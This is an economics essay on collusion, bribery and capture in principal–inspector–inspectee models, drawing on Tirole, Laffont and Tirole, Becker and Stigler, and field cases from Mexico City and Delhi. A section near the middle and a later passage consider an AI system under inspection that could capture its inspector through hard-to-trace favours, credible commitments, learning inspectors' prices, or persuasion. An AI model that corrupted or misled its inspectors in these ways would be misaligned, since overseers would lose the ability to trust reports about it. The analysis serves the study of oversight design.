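# Collusion and Capture of Inspectors in Principal–Supervisor–Agent Models

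## Why might an inspector side with the party it inspects?

A government cannot watch every factory and shareholders cannot read every ledger, so they rely on inspectors and auditors to check that rules are kept. Economists describe three parties: the principal, who wants the rules kept and depends on reports; the inspector, who observes and reports; and the inspectee, who is inspected. (Papers in this field usually write "supervisor", "monitor" or "auditor" for the inspector and "agent" for the inspectee.) Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives examples from different settings: a foreman watches workers for a manager, a defence department watches contractors for a government, and a Ph.D. adviser vouches for a student to the economics profession. In each case the inspector knows more than the principal and can use that advantage to cover for the inspectee.

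Car inspection in Mexico City shows how an inspector can come to side with the inspectee. Since 1990 every vehicle there has had to pass an emissions test twice a year. The city is the principal, the technician at the test centre is the inspector, and the car owner is the inspectee. To prevent cheating, a computer reads the exhaust directly and nobody can type in a reading. But the technician does type in the car's registration details. For a bribe, the technician tests another customer's clean car, called a "donor car", and files the result under the dirty car's number plate.

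Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, recounts that in 2002 undercover newspaper reporters took a car with substandard emissions to seven randomly chosen testing centres, and six sold them a certificate for a "tip" of between 5 and 40 US dollars. Oliva then searched the city's 2003 records for runs of very similar readings listed under quite different vehicles, a sign that a donor car had been tested in their place. She found this pattern at 63 of the 80 centres. She estimates that at least 9.6 percent of the owners of old cars paid a bribe, which averaged about 20 dollars. A legitimate test cost 16 dollars. The owner avoids repairs and repeat visits, the technician earns extra money, and the pollution harms people who don't know about the deal.

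### Why honesty is cheap without side payments

For example, a factory might discharge waste into a river instead of treating it. Hiding the discharge is worth π = 100 to the factory. If the inspector reports it, the factory pays a penalty of k = 200. The inspector earns a fixed wage w and can report a discharge or no discharge, regardless of what it saw. A false report later comes to light with probability q = 0.2, perhaps through a spot recheck, a tip or dead fish downstream. The principal then dismisses the inspector, who loses the wage, but the factory keeps its gain because the evidence against it has gone by then. The set-up follows *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), but the numbers are illustrative.

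Suppose first that no money can pass between the factory and the inspector. The inspector earns w for a true report but has a one-in-five chance of losing it for a false one, so it tells the truth. The factory expects 100 − 200 = −100 from discharging its waste and 0 from treating it, so it chooses treatment. This works at any positive wage, so the principal doesn't have to pay more than it takes to fill the post.

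Tirole reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting. An inspector who receives a constant income, whatever it reports, has no incentive to lie. If the inspector dislikes risk, the constant income also insures it, so the principal need only pay the lowest wage that gets it to take the job. The principal ends up as well informed as if it had done the inspecting itself. Honest reporting doesn't require a bonus as long as the inspector has no interest of its own in the answer, and a large bonus for finding violations could even give it a reason to invent some.

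### What a hidden payment changes

A wage of 50 secures honest reports when there are no bribes, but not when the factory can secretly pay the inspector. A false report costs the inspector 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average. If the factory has already discharged its waste, the report saves it a penalty of 200, so any payment between 10 and 200 leaves both better off. If the factory makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 11, the inspector accepts and the factory clears 100 − 11 = 89.

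A side contract is a hidden agreement between the inspector and the inspected party about what the inspector will report and what the party will pay for it. Economists call it collusion when the two act on such an agreement at the principal's expense.

What the inspectee gains from the inspector's silence is its stake, and the stake sets the most it would pay. In the factory's case one has to be careful about timing. Once the waste is in the river, silence is worth the full 200. But a factory that expects to pay 150 will not discharge at all, since it would lose 50 on the whole venture. To deter the discharge, then, the principal has to push the price of silence up to 100 and no further. (How high a wage that takes is the question Becker and Stigler made famous.)

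The split of the gains also matters. A party's bargaining power is the share of the gains from a side contract that it can secure for itself. An inspector who could dictate terms would demand a payment of nearly 200, and a factory that expected this would treat its waste. A greedy inspector with strong bargaining power therefore deters pollution about as well as an honest one. The factory does best when the inspector will accept a small payment.

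In Tirole's own, bleaker example, a production engineer samples the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrived. If the engineer and the worker can secretly trade favours, they choose whichever report brings in the most money and split it. The principal learns nothing, however much it pays, and would do better not to hire the engineer. Tirole notes that this extreme result depends on the principal having no other sign of quality. In the factory example, q provides that sign. If q were zero, no wage could make the inspector's report informative, because the inspector would never lose its job for lying.

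Ortner and Chassang interpret the case without bribes as the short run and the case with bribes as the long run. At first, a factory may take the inspector's behaviour as given. Later, it tries offering a bribe and learns that inspectors respond. If this interpretation is right, good results in an inspection scheme's first year are weak evidence that it will still work in its fifth.

Cash is the simplest bribe to model but probably the least common in the settings Tirole had in mind, because it is conspicuous and can serve as proof of collusion. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking and by blaming their troubles on somebody higher up. Defence contractors hire the civil servants they have dealt with. The principal may see the favour and still be unable to act on it, because the contractor can always claim that it hired the official for talent.

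No court will enforce a collusive bargain between an inspector and the party it inspects, so each side needs another reason to keep its word. Tirole's main explanation is that each expects to deal with the other again. For short acquaintances, he points to a sense of honour, social custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face. Ortner and Chassang avoid the problem by assuming that the inspector destroys the evidence in front of the factory's people, so neither side has to trust the other.

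### Evidence, threats and capture

The damage a side contract can do depends on whether the inspector reports hard evidence or soft information. An inspector can hide hard evidence but cannot forge it. For example, it can pour away a water sample full of solvent, but it cannot fake one from a clean river if samples are sealed by a method it cannot imitate. Soft information, such as "The managers seemed to take safety seriously", cannot be checked, so the inspector can report it truthfully or falsely. With hard evidence, the principal has to worry only that the inspector will stay silent, whereas any report of soft information might be false, including a damning one.

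Most real inspections fall between hard information, which can't be forged, and soft information, which can be forged without risk. The factory's inspector can file either report but has a one-in-five chance of being caught if it lies. In Mexico City, exhaust readings were nearly impossible to fake but easy to assign to the wrong car, so inspectors cheated by recording one car's reading as another's.

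An inspector that can make a false accusation can also threaten to make one. Extortion means using the threat of a harmful report, or of some other harm, to extract payment or obedience from the other party to a side contract. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, studied driving licences in Delhi and found that officials failed applicants at a high rate whether or not they could drive. Applicants responded by paying middlemen, who bribed the official and spared them the exam. The middlemen's prices hardly varied with driving skill, so being a good driver saved an applicant very little. Ordinary bribery lets violators avoid punishment, but extortion also makes people who follow the rules pay, which weakens their incentive to follow them.

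In Ortner and Chassang's basic model, an inspector cannot extort a factory by threatening to file a false report, because if the factory refuses to pay, the inspector gains nothing by filing the report and would risk its wage. If the inspector can commit in advance to filing it, a clean factory will pay too. Threats can also come from an inspectee that is able to hurt the inspector.

Capture is a broader term than collusion, covering any way an inspector or regulator comes to serve the interests of the inspected party, whether through favours, future jobs, a shared outlook or persuasion. A captured inspector need not have made a deal with anyone. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, discusses the three-party model, revolving doors (officials moving to jobs in the industry they regulated), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure.

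In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" it governs. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Political scientists and historians had been describing manipulated regulators since the 1950s, and Stigler added an economic explanation of how this happens. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, studied individual enforcers rather than agencies, and how pay might keep them honest. Antle (1984), in *Auditor Independence*, applied principal–agent theory to auditors. Tirole, in a 1985 working paper published in revised form in 1986, modelled the principal, inspector and inspectee as a single hierarchy and focused on the coalition between inspector and inspectee.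 Most later models of collusion build on that paper.

### When the inspectee is far more capable

All of this work is about people and firms, and it assumes that the inspected party has roughly human intelligence and resources. An AI system under inspection might one day have much more of both. But in this setting, "more capable" combines five assumptions, any of which could hold without the others, and each safeguard against collusion depends on different ones.

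If the factory's gain π rises from 100 to 10,000, it can profitably pay a hundred times as much for silence, so any safeguard that works by outbidding the bribe becomes more expensive. With the penalty still at 200, the factory would discharge its waste even under an honest inspector, since it would keep 10,000 − 200 = 9,800. Ortner and Chassang rule this out by assuming that the penalty k exceeds π. For a very large π, the principal would need either an even larger penalty or a way to use the report to stop the discharge itself.

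An inspectee that wants to bribe its inspector may not have the means. Ortner and Chassang mention a model by Baliga and Sjöström in which the inspectee has no resources of its own and can pay the inspector only out of what the principal pays it. At the other extreme, a very capable inspectee might be able to offer things that no firm could, such as the answer to a problem the inspector has worked on for years. Such help would also be easy to explain away, much like the contractor's talented new employee, and rules against cash gifts would not cover it.

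An inspector might also side with a machine that can make firmer promises and threats than a person can. Side contracts between people are fragile because either party can cheat, and rotating inspectors is meant to keep them fragile by limiting how long the parties know each other. A machine that could make a believable commitment at the first meeting would not need that time. Greater intelligence may not bring this ability, because the inspector has to believe the promise, and people might trust a machine's word less than a colleague's.

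Better knowledge of the inspector helps a briber. The factory in the example knew that the inspector's price was 10, but real bribers have to guess. Suppose half of all inspectors would take 10 and the other half, who have stronger consciences, would hold out for 120. If the factory cannot tell them apart, offering 11 gains it 89 half the time and loses it 100 the other half, for an average of −5.5, while offering 121 always loses it 21. It therefore treats its waste. If it could learn each inspector's price after the discharge and before making the offer, it would average (89 − 21) / 2 = 34, and it would pollute. Safeguards that keep the inspector's incentives secret depend on this ignorance, and they may survive an inspectee of unlimited wealth if it cannot discover those incentives.

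Persuasion by stronger arguments fits the factory model least well, because it involves no bribe or side contract. If the factory persuades the inspector that the discharge is harmless or never happened, the inspector files a false report in good faith. A higher wage gives the inspector more to lose from being wrong, which might make it more careful, but there is no bribe for it to refuse. Adding inspectors helps only if the argument that convinces one of them fails to convince the others.

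## What does it cost a principal to prevent collusion?

Even if nobody ever offers a bribe, a principal worried about collusion has to pay inspectors extra for reporting what they find, and may settle for weaker contracts and stiffer rules than it would choose if it trusted them. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, describe attempts at collusion as only the "tip of the iceberg". They see the larger part as the rules and policies that organisations adopt to prevent it.

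### Where a bribe can pay

In Tirole's 1985 working paper, the production engineer can report any number of faulty pieces, and bribery makes him worthless to the principal. In the 1986 published version, the inspector has hard evidence and still has some value to the principal despite the possibility of bribery.

In that version, a worker's output depends partly on effort and partly on productivity, which may be high or low for reasons outside the worker's control. The worker knows which it is. The principal sees only the output, so it cannot tell a productive worker who is taking it easy from an unproductive one who is working hard. The inspector sometimes obtains proof of the worker's productivity and sometimes finds nothing. That leaves four possible states:

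| Productivity | What the inspector has | Would the worker pay for silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proof | No, because the proof excuses the low output |
| Low | Nothing | There is nothing to hide |
| High | Nothing | There is nothing to hide |
| High | Proof | Yes, because the proof shows that the worker could do more |

Bribery is a danger only in the last state, when the inspector has proof that the worker's productivity is high. The worker can secretly pay the inspector to report finding nothing, and the principal cannot object because inspections often do find nothing. To prevent this, the principal must pay the inspector more for proof of high productivity than for an empty report, by at least the amount the worker would offer as a bribe. This is expensive because Tirole's inspector dislikes risk and must be paid more on average to accept an income that depends on what it finds.

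The worker and the inspector don't necessarily profit from being able to collude. Tirole pointed out in 1985 that a principal who expects them to collude will adjust their terms until each is only just willing to take the job.

### The price of an efficient firm's secret

Laffont and Tirole applied this reasoning to a regulated monopoly in a paper published in 1991, and they included the model in a 1993 book. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the inspector, and the firm is the inspectee. The firm's costs may be naturally high or low, and its managers can reduce them through effort that Congress cannot observe. Congress covers the firm's costs and adds a payment for the effort.

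Suppose the firm makes ten units of a product, at an initial cost of 24 per unit if it is high-cost and 20 if it is efficient. Each unit of effort lowers the unit cost by 1, and an effort of e costs the managers e²/2. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is Laffont and Tirole's. Congress asks a high-cost firm to bring its unit cost down to 16. That takes an effort of 8, which costs the managers 32, so Congress pays them 32. An efficient firm that poses as high-cost can reach 16 with an effort of only 4. That costs its managers 8, so they keep the other 24 of the payment.

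Economists call this 24 an informational rent, because the firm earns it only by knowing something that Congress does not. Without evidence, Congress has to leave an efficient firm the 24. If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, Congress can pay only for the effort needed and the firm loses the rent, so the agency's silence is worth 24 to the firm.

Getting money or favours to an official is usually wasteful. Cash carries a risk of prosecution, and an official would rather have the price of an expensive dinner than the dinner. Some also dislike betraying the public. Laffont and Tirole sum up these frictions in one number, λ: each unit of value that the agency receives costs the firm 1 + λ. The firm will match a reward of R for proof only if (1 + λ)R is less than its rent, so the smallest reward that prevents bribery is

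R = rent / (1 + λ).

If λ is 3, Congress can outbid the firm with a reward of 6. If λ is 1, it needs 12, and if λ is 0.2, it needs 20. With no frictions, it must pay 24. Even when laws against gifts and restrictions on future jobs stop no one outright, they can save the principal money by making favours more expensive to deliver.

### Shrinking the stake

Congress can also reduce what an efficient firm gains from the agency's silence. When the agency has found nothing, Congress could ask a firm that claims high costs to reach a cost of 18 per unit instead of 16. A high-cost firm then needs an effort of 6, which costs 18. An efficient firm pretending to be high-cost needs an effort of only 2, which costs 2, so its rent falls from 24 to 16.

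High-cost firms now produce less efficiently. Production costs rise by 20 while the managers save effort worth 14, a net loss of 6. Economists call such a contract low-powered because the firm gains little by cutting costs. At the extreme, a cost-plus contract covers whatever the firm spends, so the firm has no reason to economise. Under that contract, an efficient firm gains nothing by posing as a high-cost firm, so it has no rent to protect and no reason to bribe anyone.

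How much effort Congress should ask for depends on λ. Suppose that two thirds of firms are efficient, that the agency finds proof half the time, and that raising a unit of tax costs society an extra third of a unit, close to Laffont and Tirole's estimate of about 0.3 for the United States. Asking for one more unit of effort raises the efficient firm's rent by 4. Congress leaves that rent to the firm when the agency finds nothing, and pays 1/(1 + λ) of it to the agency when it finds proof. The effort level that best balances these payments against the waste from weak incentives is 8 − 2/(1 + λ).

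| Friction in hidden payments | Effort asked of a high-cost firm | Efficient firm's rent | Agency's reward for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery impossible | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| λ = 3 | 7.5 | 22 | 5.5 |
| λ = 1 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| λ = 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |

Being able to bribe makes the efficient firm worse off. Its rent falls from 24 to 16 as bribery becomes easier. Society also loses. When λ is zero, paying the agency 24 and leaving the contracts unchanged lowers expected welfare by about 2.7. Weakening the incentives as well reduces the loss only slightly, to about 2.2.

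Leniency can also shrink the stake. If Congress lets an efficient firm keep 8 even after the agency has exposed it, the firm has only 16 left to protect. Laffont and Tirole find that this may be worthwhile when the agency is much more risk-averse than the firm, because a large but uncertain reward is then an expensive way to pay the agency.

In a richer version of the model, where output can vary, Laffont and Tirole add residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and who, like the firm, may want the agency to hide evidence. Congress orders less from a high-cost firm when it has no evidence about its costs. Proof of high costs therefore leads to more output and more pollution, and the residents would pay the agency to suppress it. Congress responds by rewarding the agency for that proof as well, and by ordering more from a high-cost firm when it has no evidence, which narrows the gap in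 output. The higher output makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress asks for more effort and leaves the efficient firm a larger rent. Better-organised residents can thus make the firm richer, although this may reverse if Congress is able to shut the firm down. Consumers have no such influence over the agency, because they want more output, which disclosure brings, and a bribe could only get the agency to hide evidence.

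### Rules in place of judgement

Congress in this model still acts on everything the agency reports. An organisation can reduce the stake further by making less depend on what an inspector reports. Tirole offers this as an explanation of bureaucracy in the 1985 paper. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent but have no power to excuse him. If he had that power, he could excuse absences in return for favours. A rule removes that discretion, and his superiors can easily check whether he followed it. The drawback is that the organisation ignores what the foreman knows.

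Tirole explains the limited rewards inside organisations in a similar way. If an employer gives a supervisor a fixed number of promotions to hand out, the supervisor cannot sell favourable reports to everyone at the employer's expense, because the total stays the same whatever he reports. He can still favour his friends, and Tirole concedes that fixing the total does not prevent collusion with a few of the workers.

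A companion paper by Laffont and Tirole, on regulatory institutions, considers mistrust of regulators as a reason to limit the instruments the law gives them, such as payments to the firm. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996), however, finds that giving middle managers more discretion can stop them from colluding with line workers, provided that the collusion harms the organisation and the two sides do not share all their information.

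### When tolerating a bribe is cheaper

A contract is collusion-proof if the inspector and the inspectee cannot jointly gain from a side contract. The collusion-proofness principle is that a principal loses nothing by considering only such contracts.

To see why, suppose that some other contract leads the firm to pay a bribe that costs it 20 but gives the inspector only 10. The principal can anticipate this and write an otherwise identical contract that pays the inspector 10 more for telling the truth and the firm 20 less. Neither of them is worse off, nobody has to hide anything, and the principal saves 10. If bribes lose no value in delivery, the principal breaks even.

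The argument is sound, but it assumes, among other things, that the principal knows which inspectors would take a bribe. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, study a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. A reward large enough to keep the dishonest ones from taking bribes also goes to the honest ones, who would have reported the truth without it. If the rent is 24 and λ is 1, preventing bribery costs 12 every time an auditor finds proof. Without the reward, the principal loses 24, but only when the auditor is dishonest. With these figures, the principal does better to tolerate bribery when more than half of auditors are honest. This comparison leaves out the damage that dishonest auditors do to deterrence, which Kofman and Lawarree count as the drawback of tolerating them.

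The principal also has to keep its word. In the example with λ at zero, Congress asks a high-cost firm for an effort of only 6, solely to reduce the efficient firm's rent. Once a high-cost firm has accepted that contract, both sides could gain by renegotiating the effort to 10, which would eliminate 8 in waste. But if an efficient firm anticipates this, it expects a rent of 32 instead of 16, and the agency's reward of 16 no longer covers it. Strausz (1996), in *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, shows that if the parties can renegotiate, the best contract in some cases necessarily leads to collusion. In the version published in 1997, Strausz finds that collusion occurs whenever the inspector's information is good enough. This is a problem for governments, which often find it hard to stick to a wasteful policy after it has served its purpose.

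An inspector's mistakes can be another reason to tolerate collusion. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) considers a manager who wants two researchers to work hard on a drug and sends a supervisor to judge each of them. A competent supervisor sees the truth, while an incompetent one sees one of the four possible combinations of working and shirking at random. If 60 percent of supervisors are competent and both researchers work hard, there is a 30 percent chance that the supervisor misjudges at least one of them, including a 10 percent chance that he judges both to have shirked.

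When the contract gives each researcher a reason to work as long as the other does, a finding that both shirked is almost certainly a mistake, and punishing them would only discourage effort. Che and colleagues show that letting the supervisor collude in certain ways helps to correct such errors, and that this is the best arrangement when the supervisor is moderately accurate. The manager should ignore a very inaccurate supervisor and prevent a very accurate one from colluding. The benefit of allowing collusion disappears when there is only one researcher, so the result is of little use to a principal with a single inspectee. Che and colleagues also cite work in which a principal tolerates bribery because doing so limits extortion, which is more harmful.

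A bribe is sometimes a cheap way to pay an inspector. Laffont and Tirole note that if residents harmed by pollution could reward the agency at less cost than the government can raise taxes, Congress might do well to let them, though they doubt that this holds in rich countries. In *Relational incentive contracts with collusion*, Troya-Martinez and Wren-Lewis (2017) study promises that no court can enforce, where a principal may be tempted to withhold a bonus once the work is done. Delegating the relationship to a supervisor who benefits from the workers' kickbacks can reduce that temptation, and the principal does best with a supervisor who only partly shares its aims.

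### Reports that nobody can check

The models so far mostly assume that the inspector holds hard evidence. When the information is soft, an inspector and an inspectee who know the same things act as one party, and the inspector, like Tirole's engineer, is no use to the principal.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, show that a soft report regains its value if the inspectee still knows something the inspector doesn't. In their model, only the supplier knows whether its cost is low or high, but both it and the inspector see a clue about the cost. If the inspector reports a clue that points to low cost, the principal orders less from a supplier that claims high cost, to make a false claim less attractive. A low-cost supplier therefore gains if the inspector instead reports a clue that points to high cost.

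Suppose that this gain is 4, and that three out of four suppliers have low costs when the clue points to low costs. The principal can offer the inspector a bet for reporting the low-cost clue. The inspector receives 4 if the supplier turns out to have low costs and pays 12 if it has high costs, so the bet is worth ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 12 = 0 on average.

The inspector would like to collect the 4 and avoid the 12 by changing its report whenever the supplier has high costs. But it has to propose this deal before it knows the supplier's cost. If claiming a high cost brings the larger order, a low-cost supplier will claim it too unless the inspector pays it 4 more to tell the truth. Avoiding the loss saves 3 on average (12 in one case out of four), and the extra payment costs 3 on average (4 in three cases out of four). So the inspector gains nothing by lying, and the principal gets its information for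 free.

This works perfectly only if the inspector doesn't mind risk. A cautious inspector wants compensation for taking the bet, so the principal makes the bet smaller by letting the clue influence the orders less. If the inspector is extremely cautious, the clue has almost no influence, so the inspector is almost useless.

A better-informed inspector helps the principal control the supplier, but can also collude with the supplier more easily, because the supplier has less left to hide from the inspector. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a perfectly informed inspector is worth no more to the principal than one who knows nothing, and that the best level of accuracy lies in between.

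### Letting the inspector write the contract

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that a principal who fears collusion can contract only with the inspector, let the inspector hire the supplier, and do just as well as if it dealt with the supplier directly. Any deal between the inspector and the supplier is then made openly, as a subcontract.

Direct contact with the supplier would give the principal one extra tool, the promise of a better payoff if the supplier refuses the inspector's side contract. But a supplier with a high guaranteed payoff no longer needs an inducement to reveal its cost to the inspector, so the two can coordinate their lies more efficiently. The principal prefers to keep that guaranteed payoff as low as possible, and so does an inspector who hires the supplier.

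The equivalence between delegation and direct control depends on the model's assumptions. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues note that delegation does worse if enough inspectors are honest or if side contracts are hard to enforce, because direct control lets the principal benefit from these obstacles to collusion. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) reports that Celik (2009) found delegation inferior in a model with three cost levels and a different pattern of information. It also describes work by Mookherjee and others in which delegation is inferior if the supplier and the inspector can make their deal before either accepts the principal's contract, since they can then agree on whether to take part at all.

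Asseyer's own contribution is to let the principal choose what the inspector learns. In his opening example, a supplier's cost is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a buyer values the product at between 2 and 3, say 2.6. Without an inspector, the buyer's best offer is a price of 1, which the supplier accepts only if its cost is 1, for an average gain of about 0.53. An honest inspector who knew the cost could raise that to 0.73, the most that trade can yield. A corrupt inspector who knew the cost would add nothing, because it would always ask for the highest price and split the proceeds with the supplier.

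The buyer can still obtain the full 0.73 from a corrupt inspector by giving it less information. Suppose the inspector learns whether the cost is 2 but cannot tell 1 from 3. The buyer lets the inspector set the price and pays a total of 2 for a completed purchase, so the inspector keeps whatever the supplier doesn't get. If the supplier refuses, the inspector pays the buyer 1.

When the inspector knows that the cost is 2, it offers the supplier 2 and keeps nothing. When it knows only that the cost is either 1 or 3, it offers 1. Half the time the supplier accepts and the inspector makes 1, and half the time the supplier refuses and the inspector loses 1. The inspector has no reason to inflate the price in return for a bribe, because every increase comes out of its own share.

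Asseyer suggests that a government could apply this in electronic procurement by showing its purchasing officers the details of a project and hiding the supplier's past performance. But the officer must be able to bear a loss. Asseyer finds that if the inspector has little money and the product is very valuable, the principal should deal with both parties directly. This seriously limits the method's use with ordinary officials, who rarely agree to pay their employer when a purchase falls through.

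### Deals before the inspection

In most of these models, the inspectee pays the inspector to lie about what the inspector has seen. The inspectee could also pay the inspector not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) call the first deal ex post collusion and the second ex ante collusion.

An agreement not to look for evidence is harder to expose than an agreement to hide it, because the inspector has nothing to destroy and can truthfully report that it found nothing. Not looking also saves the inspector some work, which increases the total gain that the inspector and the agent can share.

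Suppose the efficient firm has a rent of 24, bribes are frictionless, and an inspection costs the agency 1 and yields proof half the time. A reward of 24 is just enough to stop the agency from hiding proof it has found. Before inspecting, though, the agency expects a reward of 12 less the cost of 1, so it would accept a little over 11 not to inspect. The firm expects to lose 12 if the agency inspects, so they can strike a deal. To prevent it, Congress has to raise the reward to 26. In general, the reward must exceed the rent by the cost of an inspection divided by its chance of success. If an inspection succeeds only one time in ten, the addition is 10 instead of 2.

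The added cost is small when inspection is cheap and usually successful. Bac and Kucuksenel, who extend Tirole's 1986 model to include the cost of inspection, find that the principal can then ignore deals not to inspect and needn't worry about whether the inspector will do the work. The danger is greater when inspections are laborious and seldom find anything, as in a search for rare faults in a complicated system.

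### A very large stake and frictionless payments

When λ is zero in the regulated monopoly, Congress pays the agency 16 for exposing an efficient firm that would otherwise have kept 16, so exposing the firm saves nothing. The agency is useful only when it proves that a firm's costs are high, because Congress can then ask for the full effort of 10 without overpaying an efficient firm. Before subtracting its basic pay, the agency in the example is worth about 3.1 to society if nobody can bribe it and about 0.9 if bribery is frictionless.

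Laffont and Tirole assume that λ is positive, as it surely is for most firms. But help from a very capable AI system might be worth a great deal to an inspector and cost the system hardly anything. Each unit of value the inspector received would then cost the system less than one unit, making λ negative. If each unit cost the system half a unit, the reward needed to prevent bribery would be twice the stake.

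A very large stake is harder to deal with if it comes from outside the principal's budget. Congress pays the monopoly's rent, so it can afford to give that money to the agency instead. But the principal can't redirect a factory's gain from dumping waste, or most of what an AI system might gain by passing an inspection. If the inspectee can offer frictionless bribes of up to 10,000 and the principal has only 1,000 to spend on a reward, the principal can't outbid the inspectee. It has to bring the stake below 1,000 by making less depend on the report. Making nothing depend on the report would remove any reason to bribe the inspector, but it would also make the inspector useless to the principal.

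## How much must an inspector be paid to refuse a bribe?

Becker and Stigler proposed in 1974 that an enforcer's job should be worth more than any bribe. The employer would pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismiss anyone it caught taking bribes. A bond that the enforcer forfeits on dismissal would have the same effect, as would a pension only for those who retire with a clean record.

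### The wage that deters a violation

In the factory example, an inspector who files a false report loses its wage w with probability q. It therefore refuses a bribe b if

qw ≥ b.

To deter the discharge, the principal needs qw to reach the factory's gain of π = 100, which takes a wage of

w = π/q = 100/0.2 = 500.

Ortner and Chassang prove that this is the lowest fixed wage that works when the factory makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. (Varying wages secretly from one inspector to another can lower the average.)

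An inspector who earns 500 would still accept a bribe of a little over 100 to hide a discharge that had already happened. The wage prevents discharges because the factory expects to have to pay that bribe and treats its waste instead. To also get truthful reports about factories that had already broken the rules, the principal would have to pay the inspector 200/0.2 = 1,000.

These figures assume that a dismissed inspector earns nothing. If the inspector could take another job at 300, dismissal would mean losing only the difference between the two wages, so the principal would have to pay 800. The required wage also depends on whether a dismissed inspector keeps the bribe. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the inspector keeps it. In Becker and Stigler's model, as Olken presents it in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT course slides, the inspector loses the bribe as well as the job, so the premium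 over the outside wage needs to be only b(1 − q)/q, which is 400 in the example.

The wage needed to make the inspector refuse a bribe rises in proportion to π. If the factory stood to gain 10,000 and the penalty exceeded that gain, the inspector would have to earn 50,000. The principal pays this wage in every period, even when nobody considers offering a bribe.

### Getting the premium back

Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover the premium by selling the job. An inspector who expects to earn 400 more than elsewhere should be willing to pay up to 400 to be hired. In theory, the employer could then keep inspectors honest at almost no cost by checking very rarely, offering an enormous premium to make up for it, and collecting that premium in advance as an entry fee. Olken points out that a government holding large entry fees would be tempted to fire people without cause.

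In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why employers so rarely demand bonds. Many workers lack the cash, but most have some savings, and employers don't usually ask even for those. Even if forfeited bonds went to charity, an employer could still threaten to forfeit a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely reasons are legal limits on penalty clauses and the harm that harsh punishments do to morale. Without large bonds, an employer has to rely on higher wages, closer checks or both.

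### Paying for each reported violation

The principal could instead pay the inspector a reward R for each reported violation. An inspector who takes a bribe gives up the reward, so the factory has to offer at least R. A reward of 100 is enough to deter the discharge, even with no wage at risk, and a reward of 200 would get the inspector to report a discharge that had already happened.

If the reward deters every factory, the principal never has to pay it, which is an advantage over the wage of 500. The regulated monopoly, by contrast, could not choose whether its costs were naturally low, so Congress had to keep paying the agency for proof.

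An inspector who is rewarded for each violation may invent violations to collect the reward. Suppose the inspector earns a wage of 50 and a reward of 100 per violation, and that false accusations, like false clearances, are discovered one time in five. An inspector who accuses a clean factory collects the reward if the lie goes undiscovered, and otherwise loses both the reward and the wage. The average gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so the threat to accuse is believable, and a clean factory has to pay the inspector 70 to be left alone.

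A polluting factory must pay the inspector a bribe of 110 to cover the forgone reward of 100 and an expected wage loss of 10. It gains 100 from the discharge, so polluting costs it 10 overall. Staying clean costs it 70, so the reward meant to deter pollution has made polluting cheaper.

A wage and a reward work better together. With a wage of 225 and a reward of 56, inventing a violation earns the inspector slightly less than it risks (0.8 × 56 = 44.8 against 0.2 × 225 = 45), so the inspector cannot credibly threaten to do it. Silence about a real violation still costs the factory 56 + 45 = 101, which is enough to deter it. This costs the principal less than half of the 500 needed with a wage alone. If the inspector's evidence is hard, the inspector cannot invent violations, and the principal can rely much more heavily on rewards.

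Rewards also distort how inspectors spend their time. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, note that an officer who earns money for each offender will neglect work that brings no personal credit, such as helping a colleague's investigation. Dividing a reward among several inspectors is a further problem.

### When a bribe is a smaller fine

A factory that pays a bribe still pays something for its violation. Polinsky and Shavell therefore treat bribery as a discount on the fine and ask how much the state should spend to prevent it.

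In one example, the fine is 10,000 dollars and officers detect 11 percent of offenders. If officers are honest, an offence costs the offender 1,100 dollars on average. A corrupt officer with strong bargaining power takes a bribe of 7,000 dollars instead, which reduces the average cost to 770. Corrupt officers can also threaten to frame some innocent people, who each pay 7,000. This costs an innocent person 231 dollars on average, so breaking the rule costs only 539 more than obeying it.

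A bribe smaller than the fine weakens deterrence, which the state could try to offset by raising the fine. If the bribe is half the fine, doubling the fine restores the original deterrent. This stops working once the fine equals the offender's entire wealth, the case Polinsky and Shavell study.

In one model, the best reward for officers is either low enough to prevent framing or high enough to prevent bribery. In the example it is $638, the most the state can pay without giving officers a reason to frame people. Preventing bribery would take a reward of $8,000. The state does better to tolerate bribery and fine those it catches, which raises the extra cost of committing an offence from $539 to $935. But if officers bargain poorly, so that bribes are small, and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is $9,600, which ends bribery but leaves some extortion.

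Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the state should not punish extortion, because an officer who can no longer demand money from an innocent person by threatening to frame him will frame him and collect the reward instead. They accept that this may not hold if framing takes effort or if some officers are bluffing.

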